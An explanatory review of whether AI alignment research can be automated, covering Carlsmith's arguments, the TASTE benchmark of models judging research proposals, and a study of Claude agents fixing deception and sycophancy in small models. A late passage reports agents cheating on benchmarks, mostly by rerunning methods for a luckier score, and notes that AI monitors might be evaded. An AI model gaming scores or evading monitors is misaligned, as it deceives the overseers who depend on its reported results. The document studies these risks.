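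The disagreement is mostly about how much conceptual work remains once the experiments are done. Carlsmith accepts that any safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to put together many kinds of evidence, but he is cautiously optimistic that building an expert-level AI researcher won't require major conceptual advances. Bowkis and colleagues think that putting the evidence together is where a catastrophic mistake is likely. Science's good record is more reassuring about individual experiments, which researchers can repeat on weak models at little risk, than about the final assessment, which developers may have only one chance to get right.

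Carlsmith also points out that companies have a strong financial incentive to learn how to evaluate complicated AI work, because they need to do so in many other fields, such as biology. But he cautions that the methods might arrive too late for alignment, and that a mistake in another field might matter less than one in alignment.

### Expert judgements of research proposals

To supervise AI researchers, people need to be able to tell a promising research proposal from a weak one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can do this, using the preferences of human researchers as the reference standard. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for experiments in AI safety, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, first alone and then in pairs, and could revise their scores after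 discussion.

At first, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers in the other pair shared that preference 53% of the time, which is little better than chance. Agreement reached 68% only when the researchers had discussed the proposals and described their confidence as strong. For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 comparisons in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. Other researchers' scores supported it an estimated 77% of the time.

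The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with these answers 60% of the time, and the lowest-scoring model agreed about 41% of the time. A model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60% on 92 comparisons, so most of these results are hard to distinguish from luck. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 scored only 48% when Baig and colleagues ran it at low reasoning effort.

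*TASTE* may show only that AI models are worse at judging alignment research than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals, rather than worse than people in general. A commenter objected that the researchers had talked to each other before settling on their answers and the models hadn't, and one of the benchmark's creators agreed that the narrower claim might be fairer. Another commenter calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either they or the models had been able to form a considered opinion.

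Another problem is that the labels record researchers' judgements, which can be wrong. If one proposal in each pair really is better and researchers make unrelated mistakes, each researcher would have to be right about 87% of the time for them to agree 77% of the time. A perfect judge would then match about 87% of the labels. A model that matched 60% would be picking the better proposal about 64% of the time, well below the researchers' 87%.

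Suppose instead that the researchers share a bias towards fashionable techniques, so that each picks the fashionable proposal 87% of the time, when it is the better one in only 60% of pairs. They will still agree with each other 77% of the time. A perfect judge would match only about 57% of their labels, so it would score lower than Fable 5. When a model scores low, we therefore know that it disagrees with the researchers, but we can't tell from the score which of them is right.

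The reasons the researchers disagreed suggest how far the labels could improve. Baig and colleagues studied transcripts of the discussions and attributed 17% of the disagreements to someone misreading a proposal and 9% to someone not knowing about relevant earlier work. More time would probably fix many of these. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, and experiments could settle some of those. In 21%, they weighed or combined a proposal's importance, novelty and chances of success differently, and there may be no correct way to do this.

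Some of the models' mistakes are visible without relying on the labels. When Baig and colleagues showed the same two proposals in the opposite order, the models' stated probabilities changed by up to 25 percentage points, although order has no bearing on quality. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels when the two proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have done worse than guessing on the 18 pairs with a shared question.

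All the proposals were for empirical research, which Carlsmith considers relatively easy to evaluate. The researchers' poor agreement is some evidence against his optimism, but they were predicting which experiments would be worth doing, whereas much of his case rests on people being able to judge experiments by their results.

### Research scored on benchmarks

Anthropic's automated researchers avoid expert preferences almost entirely. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents the job of fixing ten known problems in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and invented facts. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them out and shared their results for up to 48 hours. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and a program calculated how much of the possible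 improvement a method had achieved on each one:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A method that raises a score from 60% to 80%, for instance, achieves half of the possible improvement. The program then combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root, so a method that achieved 90% of the possible improvement on one benchmark, 60% on another and nothing on a third would score zero overall, even though its ordinary average is 50%. The agents therefore couldn't score well by fixing a problem on one benchmark and ignoring the others.

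The best methods reduced all ten problems and also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. They don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a separate test, agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. Yet Opus 4.8, the model behind the agents, had a score on *TASTE* that was hard to distinguish from guessing. It may be good at choosing experiments that improve a known measure but poor at judging which questions matter for safety, or the labels in *TASTE* may be too noisy to show how good its judgement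 is.

Chen and colleagues describe this kind of work as comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. That is true of each score, but people had to judge the benchmarks adequate before the agents started. The researchers read roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses for each benchmark, and accepted it only if it met four criteria. By the rule of three, even if they found no faults in 25 randomly chosen examples, up to 12% of the benchmark could still be faulty.

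Reading examples also can't show that a benchmark covers everything people mean by deception. The unseen benchmarks are better evidence, because a method that had learned only the quirks of the original tests would probably have failed on them. Using several benchmarks was important, since Chen and colleagues found that agents which worked on only one did not produce a fix that carried over. They also ran open-ended conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour, and the best methods beat the original models on almost every problem. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted and judged these conversations, so the results depend partly on how well it recognises each problem.

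The researchers' choices also determined which side effects counted. They rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. All ten winning methods lowered the score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The methods still passed because the test was so small that a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points before the researchers could be confident it was real. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this check can rule out a collapse in ability but not smaller changes.

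They also evaluated the process, in Carlsmith's sense. One AI monitor read each method's code before the agents could run it, and another searched the records afterwards and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a winning method. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so agents that tried harder might escape it.

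Chen and colleagues had one model align a slightly more capable one, which is a step towards the plan that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% in the open-ended conversations, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Whether it was nearly as safe in practice depends on how well those conversations represent real use.

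In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) points out that people still have to decide which numbers are worth improving and why. Automating the measurable work could give them more time for this. Chen and colleagues note that some problems have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Their agents can't work on such a problem until somebody notices it and finds a way to measure it.
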